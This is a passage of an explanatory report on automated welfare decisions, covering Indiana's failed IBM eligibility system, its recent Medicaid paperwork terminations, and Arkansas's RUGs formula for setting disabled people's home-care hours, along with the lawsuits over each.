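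By December 2007, two months after the first counties switched, about 11,000 documents were unprocessed. By early 2009 the backlog was nearly 283,000, according to Eubanks's book, which Wu and Meyer cite. The book also describes call-centre workers who were so far behind that they recommended denials prematurely to make their work look timely, and told people to reapply or appeal, either of which could take months.

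The state halted the expansion in January 2009 and asked IBM for a corrective plan in March. The two sides agreed on one in July. Meanwhile, a bill in the state Senate would have required a state caseworker to be present in every township office to help applicants. Daniels cancelled the contract before the end of the year, calling the project a "flawed concept that simply did not work out in practice".

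Its replacement, the "hybrid" system, kept online applications but moved eligibility decisions back to local offices, where people had more chance of meeting a caseworker. ACS, IBM's main subcontractor, stayed on to work directly for the state, which still relied on it for much of the processing.

### What the courts decided

The ACLU's lawsuit reached the Indiana Supreme Court as *Perdue v. Gargano*. Dickson's 2012 opinion settled three questions.

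The denial letters explained so little that they violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures, although the trial court had found them adequate.

The Supreme Court reversed the trial court's ruling that FSSA could not deny food stamps to an applicant for failing to cooperate in establishing eligibility. FSSA could therefore still deny an application for a mere failure to cooperate.

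The third question was what the agency owed Perdue because of her disabilities. The court held that she was entitled to reasonable accommodations when applying, but not necessarily to a caseworker or case-management services.

The ruling on letters helped people who could act on the information they received. An applicant who learns that her tax return lacks an attachment can send it or appeal. But the ruling leaves applicants to find the agency's mistakes themselves, after the decision. None of the three holdings required a state employee to call someone or search for a missing page before approving a refusal. The disability ruling came closest, because a person entitled to help with an application may need a staff member to provide it.

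IBM and the state, meanwhile, were suing each other over the contract. Judge David Dreyer ruled in 2012 that the state had breached it, and awarded IBM $52 million. "Neither party deserves to win this case," he wrote, as The Nation reported. On appeal, the Indiana Supreme Court held in 2016 that IBM had committed a material breach, meaning one serious enough to go to the heart of the agreement. Another judge then set the state's damages at $128 million. The state also owed IBM money, mostly for taking over IBM's subcontracts, so IBM had to pay about $78 million after the two debts were offset. The Supreme Court upheld that result in 2019.

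The state's complaint against IBM, its contractor, included stories of individual applicants, such as a woman who missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She called the call centre to explain, but lost her benefits anyway. A state employee officially had the final say and should have stopped the refusal.

The courts had to decide only whether IBM had delivered what it promised, so they did not need to resolve this. Neither lawsuit therefore established what state employees looked at before approving a refusal, or how often they disagreed.

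Appeals sometimes corrected these mistakes. Omega Young lost her benefits for "failure to cooperate", and with them her medication, food stamps and free transport to medical appointments. She could not pay her rent. She died on 1 March 2009 and won her appeal the next day, as Eubanks told NPR (2018). The appeal overturned the decision, but only after months in which she had needed the benefits.

### Paperwork terminations in 2025 and 2026

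Mitch Roob, who led FSSA when the state signed with IBM, is leading it again, and the agency is again ending many people's benefits over paperwork. In April 2026, 87,136 people in Indiana were due to renew their Medicaid. The state closed 46 percent of those cases, or about 40,000, for procedural reasons, according to Larry in Fishers' *Indiana Medicaid eligibility changes draw scrutiny*, a local news site's summary of recent investigations. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees Medicaid, also reports a rate of 46 percent, the highest of any state that month, and its *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility Operations and Enrollment Snapshot* (2026) puts the national rate at 15 percent.

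FSSA's own data, which Smith (2026) obtained for *More than numbers*, show a similar pattern. They cover more than 1.7 million renewals due between March 2025 and June 2026. The table shows what happened to the 110,382 due in June 2026.

| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed | 20,834 | 18.9% |
| Closed for "noncompliance" | 38,732 | 35.1% |
| Found ineligible | 7,875 | 7.1% |
| Other, including pending cases and transfers within Medicaid | 42,941 | 38.9% |

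The agency reported procedural closures for 36 to 40 percent of renewals in the last four months of 2025, somewhat below the 44 to 46 percent in preliminary federal data for October to December. In both sets of data, far more people lost coverage over paperwork than because they were found ineligible.

Some of these people had moved away, found other insurance or started earning too much, and had no reason to return a form, but many still wanted Medicaid. In September 2025 the state was due to close more than 57,000 people's cases, about four-fifths of them for noncompliance. Nearly 20,000 of those people sent in information before the closure took effect, and about 55 percent of the whole group were back on Medicaid within a year. Some may have become eligible again in the meantime, so not every return means the closure was a mistake. But the returns do suggest that a missing form doesn't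 reliably show that someone has left the programme for good.

The trouble began before Roob's return, when regular Medicaid reviews resumed in 2023. Federal rules had kept states from removing most people from the program during the pandemic. KFF Health News (2023) reported that 53,000 people in Indiana lost coverage in the first month of renewed reviews, 89 percent of them for procedural reasons. Ed Clere, a Republican state representative, called the numbers "staggering" and questioned officials about forms they had mailed to old addresses.

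Indiana has since added reporting requirements through a 2025 law. *Which states are seeing the largest declines in child Medicaid/CHIP enrollment?* (2026), from the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, names these requirements as a likely contributor to a 19.8 percent fall in children's enrolment, the steepest in the country. Klemann (2026) reports that the state also introduced renewal forms that recipients must return. Total enrolment fell by 343,000 in the year to June 2026.

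Indiana, meanwhile, has made less use of automatic renewal, in which a state renews a person's Medicaid from records the government already holds, without asking the person for anything. It renewed between 49,000 and 57,000 people a month this way in the spring and summer of 2025. From September it renewed about 20,000 a month, and in March 2026 it renewed only 11,201. Nationally, 47 percent of people due for renewal in April 2026 kept their coverage this way. Automation had a bad reputation in Indiana after the IBM project, but automatic renewal could have spared thousands of people the forms that later led to their losing coverage.

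### Documents in a queue

Several families say they returned the paperwork but the agency did not read it in time. Ruth Hevelone's son, who has autism, lost Medicaid after documents she had submitted on 22 May sat on an FSSA worker's task list, according to an investigation by the television station WRTV that Larry in Fishers summarised. A former FSSA employee sent one email on the family's behalf, and the agency restored the coverage within hours. The family still lost several months of the income the boy's father received as his caregiver.

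In Indiana House Democrats' *Garcia Wilburn responds to Medicaid disenrollment investigation*, state representative Victoria Garcia Wilburn said of the families WRTV had interviewed that the system "shut their coverage off automatically" while their paperwork was pending. If she is right, no caseworker had to decide to close those cases, whereas in the IBM years a state employee had to approve a refusal.

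Lisa Moore, whose husband has Parkinson's disease, described a similar case in Indiana Public Media's *The human cost of fighting fraud, ending emergency Medicaid* (2026). The agency ended his benefits because the couple had not answered a letter that she says never came. She went to the local office daily with thousands of pages of documents, and an employee told her they were in a queue and nobody had looked at them. Kari Nowlin, who helps disabled and older people with their claims, has seen clients with date-stamped proof that they had handed in documents the state said were missing. She blames a severe staff shortage in the local offices, not the workers.

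Ellie Dahlkamp, a 22-year-old from Fort Wayne, found that FSSA had denied her application four days before her deadline for sending proof. *‘Powerless’* (Smith, 2026) reports that staff at the local office told her they had assumed she couldn't provide it in time. She was rationing a blood thinner while she waited for a new decision. Her account closely resembles Eubanks's description of premature denials under IBM, although one case can't show that the practice is common.

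FSSA rejects the charge that it ignores applications. A spokesperson told Indiana Public Media that this was "patently false", disputed that any employee was making the charge, and said the agency was committed to accurate and timely decisions. Privacy rules prevented it from discussing the cases WRTV had investigated. It told Smith that changes in state and federal rules had made the required checks "more stringent", and that members should pay close attention to deadlines. It did not answer questions about staffing or the fall in automatic renewals, but in April 2026 it had announced that it was hiring 400 people to help with eligibility checks.

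Roob has defended the wider policy. He said that more frequent reviews and the forms recipients must return, among other measures, had helped close Medicaid's budget deficit, and that it was "not even FSSA's job to keep you eligible". Saving money by removing ineligible people is a legitimate aim, but more forms will not correct mistakes by state employees. According to Larry in Fishers, the agency's own programme-integrity report traced many of the eligibility errors in its sample to such mistakes.

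Outsiders can't tell how often documents sent on time go unread. FSSA does not record whether people send information online, by post or in person, and keeps no county figures on how renewals end, so even the agency would struggle to find the step that fails most often. Some of the checking now happens outside the agency. Eskenazi Health, a large public hospital system in Indianapolis, employs more than 90 specialists who help patients enrol or get their coverage back. They do much of what a family's caseworker once did, but they can't decide cases.

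The state has also tightened its disability assessments, although it paused denials of the related home-care services in September (Sandweiss, 2026, *Medicaid waiver denials paused amid rush to process*). Ordinary renewals will become harder from January 2027, when many adults on Medicaid will have to show 80 hours of work or other approved activity a month unless they qualify for an exemption. That will make Medicaid more like TANF, which lost the largest share of its recipients of any programme under IBM because of its frequent reporting and work rules. In October 2026, officials warned that 58,000 people were not yet in compliance (Thorp, 2026, *State warns tens of thousands in Indiana out of compliance*).

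## Arkansas: how a nurse's answers became a fixed number of care hours

Indiana divided each case among people who mostly never met the applicant, whereas in Arkansas a nurse still visited each person at home, asked about their health and watched them move. From 2016, a formula used the answers she typed in to set the person's hours of care, which nurses had previously decided.

A paid aide helps recipients with tasks such as getting out of bed, washing, using the toilet and eating. Arkansas pays for this care through a Medicaid waiver, under which the federal government relaxes some of its rules so that a state can serve a particular group. The programme is meant to keep people out of nursing homes, and recipients must be frail or disabled enough to qualify for one. It also saves money. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a 2017 briefing from lawyers who were suing the Arkansas Department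 of Human Services (DHS), reports that the department put the average yearly cost at about $18,200 for a person in the programme, compared with $50,100 for someone in an institution.

### When nurses set the hours

Until the end of 2015, the state ran two programmes, ElderChoices for people aged 65 and over and another for younger adults with physical disabilities. Before 2013, a DHS nurse went to the applicant's home, asked about 30 questions and set the applicant's weekly care hours. The maximum was 56 hours for younger adults and, in practice, 48 in ElderChoices. Nurses had wide leeway within those limits.

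Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiff hands. She received the full 56 hours of care a week, or eight a day. The Verge described her routine in a 2018 investigation. An aide arrived at 8 a.m., helped her out of bed and into the bathroom, and made breakfast. The aide came back at lunch and again in the evening, then put her to bed, where she stayed in the same position for 11 hours.

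In 2013 the Arkansas Department of Human Services (DHS) introduced ArPath, an electronic assessment with more than 280 questions. DHS says it at first used ArPath only to decide who was eligible. Nurses had about nine times as many questions to ask as before, but still set the hours of care themselves.

On 1 January 2016 the department merged the two programmes into ARChoices, which had room for just over 8,000 people. It also began using Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), a classification that turned the ArPath answers into care hours. Federal officials had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would adopt an "objective tool" for this purpose.

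| Period | What the nurse completed | What set the weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | Paper form, about 30 questions | The nurse's judgement |
| 2013–2015 | ArPath, more than 280 questions | The nurse's judgement |
| 2016–2018 | ArPath, more than 280 questions | The RUGs formula |

### From 280 answers to 23 groups

ArPath is an electronic version of the home-care questionnaire published by interRAI, an international network of health researchers. interRAI's president, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, started developing algorithms for nursing homes in the 1980s. According to the University of Michigan School of Public Health's *Faculty Profile*, he led the national work on RUG-IV, a version of those algorithms used to pay nursing homes.

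Errors in such a formula do less harm when it sets a nursing home's payments than when it sets one person's care hours. If a resident is placed in too low a group, the home receives too little money for that resident, but it can still move staff from someone who needs less help. Arkansas attached hours directly to each group, so a person placed in too low a group got too few hours, and someone living alone with a visiting aide had no other staff to make up the difference.

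The nurse scored how much help the person needed with many everyday activities, from 0 to 6. A 0 meant the person was independent, 1 that they needed things set up for them, and 2 that they needed supervision. The higher scores meant limited assistance (3), extensive assistance (4), maximal assistance (5) and total dependence (6). She also recorded diagnoses, symptoms and treatments.

Only about 60 of these items affected the hours. They included diagnoses such as multiple sclerosis and pneumonia, treatments such as dialysis, and symptoms such as fever and weight loss. They also covered how much help a person needed to turn over in bed, use the toilet and eat.

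The software then used a kind of flowchart to place the person in one of 23 groups. VHCA's *Calculation Guide 48 RUG IV* (2024), a manual for nursing homes, explains how this sorting can work in a related version with 48 groups. Staff check the categories in order, starting with Extensive Services, then Rehabilitation, two levels of Special Care and several others, and ending with Reduced Physical Function. The person goes into the first group whose conditions they meet.

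A new illness can move someone to a different branch of the flowchart, where other answers matter. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who represented the recipients, said that catching pneumonia could therefore reduce a person's hours. Fries denied this and said the algorithm accounted for it. In a top-down sort, a new illness could reduce someone's hours only if the state had assigned fewer hours to an earlier group in the sequence than to a later one.

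### How one answer could change the result

For some people, scoring 3 instead of 4 on one of a few items meant losing dozens of care hours a month. The example below uses the real scoring scale, but the cut-off and hours are invented to keep it simple. Suppose a woman gets 37 hours a week if she scores at least 4 on three of these four activities, and 28 otherwise.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
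| Turning over in bed | 4 | 4 |
| Getting on and off the toilet | 4 | **3** |
| Using the toilet | 4 | 4 |
| Eating | 2 | 2 |
| Activities scored 4 or more | 3 | 2 |
| **Weekly hours** | **37** | **28** |

Her total score has fallen 7 percent, from 14 to 13, but her hours have fallen 24 percent, or about 39 hours a month. Her condition may not have changed. Perhaps last year's nurse saw the aide take some of her weight as she moved to the toilet, and this year's nurse saw the aide only steady her. A nurse who set the hours herself could have taken off an hour or two for that difference, or none.

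Fries told The Verge, without calling such results wrong, that with any of these systems "there are always people at the margin who are going to be problematic". That is true of any rule with a cut-off, including an income limit. But someone can usually check income against a payslip, while the difference between "limited" and "extensive" assistance depends on what a nurse sees during a visit.

Nurses also gave strange answers when they took some questions literally. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

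### The state's choice of hours

Research on how much care people use can suggest that one group needs, say, twice as much care as another, but the state must still decide how many hours to provide. It could give the two groups 15 and 30 hours, or 25 and 50, and keep the same ratio.

DHS chose how many hours each group would receive in Arkansas. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, DHS admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to set those hours. The highest allowance was 81 hours a week, far above the old maximum, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for it. Two months later, only 158 people, or about 2 percent of those in the programme, were in the group that received 46 hours. Most recipients were allowed fewer than 40, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

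It is unclear whether the Arkansas Department of Human Services set the hours low to save money. Craig Cloud, a senior official, completed the department's *Financial Impact Statement* for the rules that created ARChoices and estimated that the whole package would add $25.1 million to state and federal spending in its first full financial year. The state's share was about $7.5 million. Cloud attributed $6.2 million of that to a higher hourly rate for personal care, and the rest to expected growth and people on the waiting list. He gave no separate estimate for the new way of setting hours.

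A recipient could therefore get too few hours for two reasons. The software might have put her in the wrong group, or the group might be right but the state had allotted it too few hours. The nurse couldn't correct either problem.

### What remained of the nurse's job

The 2016 programme rules still seemed to put the nurse in charge. Under Arkansas Administrative Code's *Rule 016.06.15-021*, which contains them, she "will determine the number of hours of attendant care services needed". Attendant care is help from an aide at home. The nurse also had to justify every service in a person's plan of care, taking into account their health, how well they could manage and what other support they had, and only she could revise the plan.

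The department's own history of the change, however, describes RUGs as the method that determined the hours. According to Legal Aid, the nurse still asked all the questions but could no longer decide the number of hours. If she thought 32 hours was too few for someone who needed help with every meal and trip to the toilet, she could not award more.

The nurse kept some influence. She chose the scores and could reassess someone whenever she thought it appropriate, for example if their health got worse. She also drew up the rest of the plan, which could include home-delivered meals and an emergency alarm. But the new answers from a reassessment went through the same formula, and delivered meals were of limited use to people who needed an aide to help them eat.

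In principle, a nurse could have deliberately raised someone's hours by recording a 4 instead of a 3. But she would have had to know which answers counted and where the cut-offs were, and Legal Aid reports that the nurses did not know how the algorithm worked. She would also have had to falsify a medical assessment. An override should let a caseworker answer honestly and still change the result.

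Nurses apparently told clients, in De Liban's summary, "It's not me; it's the computer." This seems to have been accurate, so there is no need to assume automation bias.

The nurses' superiors could not explain the result either. By 2017 Cloud was director of the division that ran ARChoices. He and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody at DHS who could explain it, so a nurse who doubted a result had no one in the department to ask. This account of the testimony comes from Legal Aid of Arkansas, which opposed them in court and had reason to pick out the most damaging parts.

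The Arkansas nurse visited the person at home and asked hundreds of questions, but had no authority over the number of care hours. The state employee who approved refusals in Indiana, by contrast, could reject a recommendation but might know the applicant only from an incomplete file.

### Who lost hours

During a seemingly routine reassessment in 2016, a nurse told Dobbs that her care would drop from 56 hours a week to 32. The 43 percent cut left her with about four and a half hours of help a day, although her condition had not improved. Dobbs says she went "ballistic" and pleaded that it was not enough. She says neither she nor the nurse seemed to understand what had happened. She began working out what she could do without, such as going to church or keeping the house clean.

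Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, serves on the city council of Cash, a tiny town in the north-east of the state. His mother, Ann, had given up her job appraising property for the county to look after him, and the programme paid her a small hourly rate for the hours in his assessment. When the state cut those hours substantially, her pay fell too, though her son still needed the same care.

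In a later state lawsuit, Ledgerwood and six other recipients alleged an average reduction of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. They said people went without food, sat in soiled clothing, missed treatments and faced a greater risk of falling, according to a summary of the case by the legal research service Midpage (2017). They also said some did not get the regular turning in bed that helps to prevent pressure sores. The state argued that such harms were speculative or that money could make up for them.

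These people had the strongest reason to sue, so their average is weak evidence about the programme as a whole. Legal Aid had heard from about 100 recipients in a year. Most of them had received at least 40 hours before the change and had lost between 20 and 60 percent of those hours. The organisation concluded that the change seemed to have hurt the most severely disabled people most.

That may be right, but its clients' cases are not enough to establish it, because people who lose many hours are more likely to call a lawyer than people who lose two. Someone already at the old maximum also had little chance of gaining. Even if the state had only replaced each nurse's decision with another nurse's, people with the most hours would on average have lost some, and people with the fewest would have gained some. Still, the people with the most hours were the least able to manage with fewer, because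 they depended on an aide for nearly everything.

The best figure for the whole programme comes from a May 2016 DHS review, which found that 47 percent of recipients, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours. DHS told a court that it did not regularly count the people who lost hours, and it did not provide figures on the size of the cuts or the increases. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell whether the programme gave out more or less care in total.

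### Who gained, and the case for a formula

The remaining 53 percent kept the same hours or gained some, and state officials said that a substantial share had gained. Ginger Elder's hours, for example, rose in 2016, 2017 and 2018, to about 30 a week, according to *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas. Elder and other recipients had sued the department, saying that it had cut or ended their care before hearing their appeals, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well it had treated her before.

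People like Elder are easy to overlook. If a nurse had given someone 20 hours when similar people elsewhere received 30, she might never have known, because she would have had nothing to compare her hours with and no cut to complain about. A formula can correct this sort of unfairness without anyone having to ask.

The state argued mainly for consistency, saying that the old system invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A spokesperson called the new assessment "much more objective". Recipients replied that nobody had shown any such bias in Arkansas. If two nurses had awarded the same person very different hours, that would have been a good reason to limit their discretion.

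Fries also defended the formula as a way to share limited resources. He said officials have to work with what they have, even if one could argue that everyone should get much more care. When the state drew up its new rules, 554 people were on the waiting list, and money spent on extra hours for one person is not available to someone else. A nurse who knows and likes her client is not well placed to weigh that person's needs against a stranger's.

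RUGs gave the same hours to any two people with the same answers to the relevant questions, but two nurses could still answer differently for the same person. De Liban said he had found wildly different scores for people whose condition had not changed, while Fries said studies suggested that this was rare. They could both be right, since a lawyer mostly meets people for whom something has gone wrong. Even rare disagreements matter, though, because a one-point difference can reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month.

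Fries criticized how Arkansas used his work. He told The Verge that he recommends letting existing recipients keep their old level of care, or at least changing it gradually. He also suggests giving staff some room to adjust the results. He said Arkansas officials ignored this advice, and he called what they did "really stupid".

The designer's advice is awkward for the state's position, though he had an interest in blaming the people who installed his system. He was the leading expert on the formula, and he did not think it should decide every case. The state could have used RUGs to suggest a number of hours and let nurses depart from it if they gave a written reason. Whether federal officials would have allowed this was later disputed.

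### Two errors in the software

The formula could produce consistent results only if the software applied it correctly, and Arkansas's software did not. The first mistake was found almost by accident. Ethel Jacobs, an elderly woman with Alzheimer's disease, and Ledgerwood had sued the department after it reduced their hours. Jacobs's case went to trial in October 2016, and Fries testified about how the algorithm worked. De Liban asked Fries whether he could use a person's assessment to sort them into a group himself.

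Fries said he could, given a little time, and looked over Jacobs's answers. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation and that the department would restore her hours. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, Judge Marshall (2016) then ruled in her favour over the inadequate notice she had received.

The Center for Information Management, which supplied the software, had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. Fries later reported to the state that this had disadvantaged about 19 percent of recipients. In a programme of about 8,000 people, that would be roughly 1,500.

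Whether this was an error depends partly on the definition of the word. The company's president, Douglas Zimmer, said that as far as he knew the company had been doing things the right way, and New York used the same version. Fries called the choice between the two versions "very, very marginal", although his report found the other one a slightly better match for Arkansas. He also thought it reasonable for the state to keep the version that gave fewer hours. The choice evidently was not marginal for Jacobs, though it may have been on average. The department had not chosen the version deliberately, because it did not know which one it was using.

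The second mistake was that the company had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and in most cases lowered their hours. Zimmer accepted that this was his company's error. Dobbs and Ledgerwood both have cerebral palsy, but it is unclear how much of the cuts to their hours, if any, the mistake explains.

No nurse could have found either mistake from what she saw. She recorded the diagnosis correctly, it appeared correctly in the assessment, and the software returned a number of hours that was possible for someone in the programme. She might well have thought the number too low, but nearly half of all recipients had lost hours, and many of those cuts were what the formula prescribed. She could not tell from an unexpectedly low number whether the software had made a mistake or the state's rules were harsh. To find out, she would have needed the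 rules, which ran to some 16 to 20 pages, and the skill to work through them by hand.

The state later began sending people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment. These could help someone spot a nurse's mistake, such as a 3 that should have been a 4, but could not have revealed the coding errors, which were in the software. A better safeguard would have been to run a sample of assessments through the software before 2016 and have someone who understood the algorithm check the resulting groups. Fries needed only a short time to check one in court.

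He was not troubled that few people could follow the algorithm. "My washing machine isn't simple," he said. But neither the nurse nor the recipient could check whether 32 hours was right as easily as the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean.

Appeals offered little protection. Recipients had 30 days to appeal, and only 10 if they wanted to keep their old hours in the meantime. If they kept those hours and lost, they owed the state for the extra care. De Liban said that at one point before the federal ruling, only nine of the 196 people who had appealed had won. Most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural arguments. Some of the others may have lost because of a coding error that neither they nor the hearing officer knew about.

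When officials learned of the cerebral palsy error, they discussed by email whether they had to compensate people who had never appealed, and suggested that these people had given up their right to challenge the decision. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a software fault that the department had not noticed. One official eventually wrote that compensating people "feels like the right thing to do" and would put the department "on the right side of the story".

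Dobbs got her hours back after the federal ruling, then lost them again when the state changed its notices and resumed using the formula. She appealed, and the department quietly restored them a second time. De Liban says this happened around the time the cerebral palsy error came to light, and suspects that officials wanted to avoid embarrassment. The department declined to answer questions, citing the ongoing lawsuit.

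## The dispute over nurses' discretion, and the same design in Indiana and Nebraska

Arkansas recipients won rulings in three lawsuits over ARChoices. The courts decided all three on procedural questions, such as what the state had to tell people before it cut their care and what it owed them while they appealed. No court decided whether a formula or a nurse should set a disabled person's hours.

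| Date | Court and case | What it decided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Federal district court, *Jacobs v. Gillespie* | The notices of cuts explained too little | Whether the cuts were right |
| November 2017 | Arkansas Supreme Court, *Ledgerwood* | Seven recipients would probably win, so a temporary order protecting them stood | Whether the rule behind RUGs was valid |
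| May 2018 | Pulaski County Circuit Court, *Ledgerwood* | The state adopted the rule without adequate public notice | Whether a formula may set hours |
| April 2019 | Arkansas Supreme Court, *Ledgerwood* | A new rule had made the state's appeal pointless | Whether the 2018 ruling was correct |
| December 2022 | Federal appeals court, *Elder v. Gillespie* | A claim for damages could go ahead | Whether officials broke the law |

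In *Jacobs*, Judge Marshall ordered the department to write its notices "in plain and clear terms", explain why it was reducing someone's care, and be as specific as it reasonably could about the person's health. The department obeyed the order and kept using the formula.

The state case began in January 2017. Arkansas law requires agencies to give the public 30 days' notice of what a new rule would do. The department's notice described the merger of two older programmes and a higher rate for personal care, but did not mention RUGs, which appeared elsewhere in a 242-page packet. In December 2015 Craig Cloud, who then ran the programme, wrote to recipients that they would keep the same services and that only the name was changing for now. Two months later Bradley Ledgerwood's hours fell from 56 a week to 32. Peggy Sanders, who had heart failure and kidney disease, went from 48 hours to 21.

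The programme's written rules were vague about whether a nurse could move someone out of the group the software had chosen. The 2017 opinion in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* makes clear that nurses had no discretion to do so. It also quotes a figure from the recipients' own brief that rather helps the state: by May 2016, RUGs had raised hours for 43 percent of recipients, nearly as many as had lost them.

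On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using RUGs for any recipient until it had adopted the rule properly, according to the department's *Court Ordered Information*. Legislators approved an emergency rule the same week. Griffen suspended that rule, calling it "deliberate and calculated disobedience", and held the department in contempt. The state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding in 2019, over a dissent by its chief justice, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. By then the department had adopted a new rule with proper notice and Griffen's court had lifted the ban, according to Justia.

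### The federal email

Department officials said that Griffen's orders left them with no way to assess anyone. Legal Aid of Arkansas replied that nurses could go back to deciding the hours. Dawn Stehle, the state's Medicaid director, wrote to federal officials to ask whether Arkansas could award hours without the algorithm.

George Failla, a deputy director at CMS, the federal Medicaid agency, answered on 12 June 2018, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette printed the main passages of his reply. Failla wrote that Arkansas had to assess people as its waiver described, and that CMS had approved no alternative to the algorithm. He added that CMS "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", and concluded that the state could not let nurses use discretion to allocate hours.

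The federal government paid about 70 percent of the programme's costs, and the department said it could withhold the money if Arkansas broke the waiver's terms. By then 870 applications were waiting and 1,360 recipients were due for their annual assessment.

From June 2018, the state department could cite the email, a written instruction from its main funder, to explain the nurse's lack of authority. Her position therefore did not necessarily reflect the department's own wish for control. Even a sympathetic state director would have risked the funding by returning to the old method.

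Kevin De Liban, Legal Aid's lawyer, said Failla was answering a "very short and slanted" letter and might not have known all the facts. He argued that federal regulations did not require an algorithm, and that from 2013 to 2015 Arkansas nurses had used an electronic assessment and still set the hours themselves. This answers Failla's general remark about discretion well, since the remark was one official's view of what CMS would approve and was hard to reconcile with what CMS had accepted for years. The argument is weaker on the waiver, because CMS had approved ARChoices expecting an objective tool and Arkansas could hardly drop the tool without asking.

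The published exchange doesn't cover the compromise that Brant Fries had recommended, in which staff could adjust the formula's result.

The state argued that care should not depend on which nurse visits. A published formula also gives people something definite to check, whereas a nurse can always say that in her professional view 32 hours is enough. The 43 percent who gained hours are some evidence that nurses had been treating similar people differently, though inconsistent scoring would also have produced some gains.

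Legal Aid replied that an allocation needs professional judgement to fit a person. Louella Jones, one of the seven plaintiffs, has cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis and a heart condition, and RUGs cut her hours from 40 a week to 19. She testified that she could not pay for more help and had no family or friends nearby. She went without food because she couldn't prepare it. A nurse can take a lack of nearby help into account, but a formula can do so only if its designers included a question about it and attached hours to the answer.

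These arguments concern different mistakes. Uniform rules reduce differences in what similar people get, while judgement is supposed to bring what each person gets closer to what they need.

### Counting minutes

The department gave up RUGs anyway. Its new rules, due to start in January 2019, based hours on the estimated minutes of help a person needs with each task. For example, if a person needed 25 minutes a day for bathing, 20 for dressing and 45 for using the toilet, the total would be 90 minutes a day, or ten and a half hours a week.

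This is much easier to dispute than a RUGs group. A recipient who thinks nobody could wash her in 25 minutes can say so, and the assessor can understand the objection. In that respect the method gave the assessor back some judgement, although it is unclear how freely she could choose the minutes.

But the same rules limited the yearly cost of each person's care. The table shows the limits the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in December 2018. The hours are a rough conversion at $18 an hour, the rate Arkansas set for a related personal-care service in 2016.

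| Person needs total or extensive help with | Yearly limit | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between places, eating and using the bathroom | $30,000 | 32 hours a week |
| Two of these | $20,000 | 21 hours a week |
| Less than that | $5,000 | 5 hours a week |

If the woman in the example needs extensive help only with using the bathroom, her limit would cover about half the hours the assessor had counted. Someone in the top group could get about 32 hours, almost exactly what Tammy Dobbs received under RUGs in 2016. Her original 56 hours would have cost about $52,000 a year. People already receiving more than $30,000 worth of care could keep all of it in 2019 and 95 percent of it in 2020.

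For the people with the greatest needs, the limit on care had mostly moved rather than disappeared, so an assessor could count 50 hours of necessary tasks and still be unable to award them. The sharp cut-offs also remained. Someone who no longer needed "extensive" help with eating could drop a level and lose up to $10,000 worth of care.

The limits were part of an effort to slow Medicaid spending by $835 million. Consultants working for the nursing-home association helped draft the rules months before recipients or most home-care providers saw them, though the department said it made every policy decision itself. A dollar limit at least makes it clear that money is short. The hours attached to each RUGs group had also reflected a choice about how to divide limited money, but few people could see that.

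*Elder* arose from this new system. A nurse employed by the contractor Optum visits each person, and an algorithm uses the answers to assign the person a tier. Ginger Elder, whose hours had risen three years in a row under RUGs, lost all her care. Jacquelyn Dearmore and Benjamin Taylor lost part of theirs. All three asked to keep their care during their appeals, as the law allowed, but the department cut it anyway and later called this a mistake. Elder went without services for about two months and the others for about three.

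They sought money from the officials responsible. Their complaint alleged that the department's computers ended or reduced benefits within ten days of a notice even if the person had appealed in time, and that at least 30 people had kept their care only after a lawyer intervened. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit refused to dismiss the case, holding that recipients had a clearly established right to adequate notice. The judges only had to decide whether the allegations, if true, would support the claim. They awarded no damages and did not consider how many hours Elder needed. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court* (2022) therefore goes too far in presenting the ruling as holding officials responsible for the cuts.

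Arkansas has since moved towards nurses' judgement in state-plan personal care, a more basic service. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Updates to the Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals* (2025) proposed dropping the single assessment tool for that service from April 2026. Instead, a registered nurse would assess each person and their doctor would prescribe the care. The nurse would work with the company that provides the care, so she might have a reason to be generous, but the state would still have to authorise the hours in advance and would normally cap them at 64 a month. ARChoices would keep its tiers, but the proposal would put the logic behind them in a manual that recipients and their lawyers could read.

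### Indiana's second review

Indiana adopted interRAI questionnaires in January 2026 for two waivers that help people with intellectual and developmental disabilities live in their communities. The result affects whether someone qualifies at all, whereas in Arkansas the main dispute was over how many hours of care people received. State district offices assess new applicants, and case-management organisations reassess current recipients every year, according to the Indiana Family and Social Services Administration's *HCBS Providers' information about interRAI Suites Assessment System*. The agency says the eligibility requirements have not changed.

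Indiana Public Media's *Lawmakers want transparency in Medicaid waiver denials* reported that denials nevertheless rose from under 1 percent to about 6 percent. The television station WTHR found that the state assessed 15,476 people in the first half of the year. The state denied 772 of them, or 5 percent, and sent another 1,721 for additional review, according to Larry in Fishers.

State representative Robin Shackleford put the denial rate at 5 to 16 percent in Indiana House Democrats' *Shackleford demands immediate pause on Medicaid waiver denials*. The higher figure seems to be a worst case that counts everyone under review as denied (2,493 of 15,476 is 16.1 percent).

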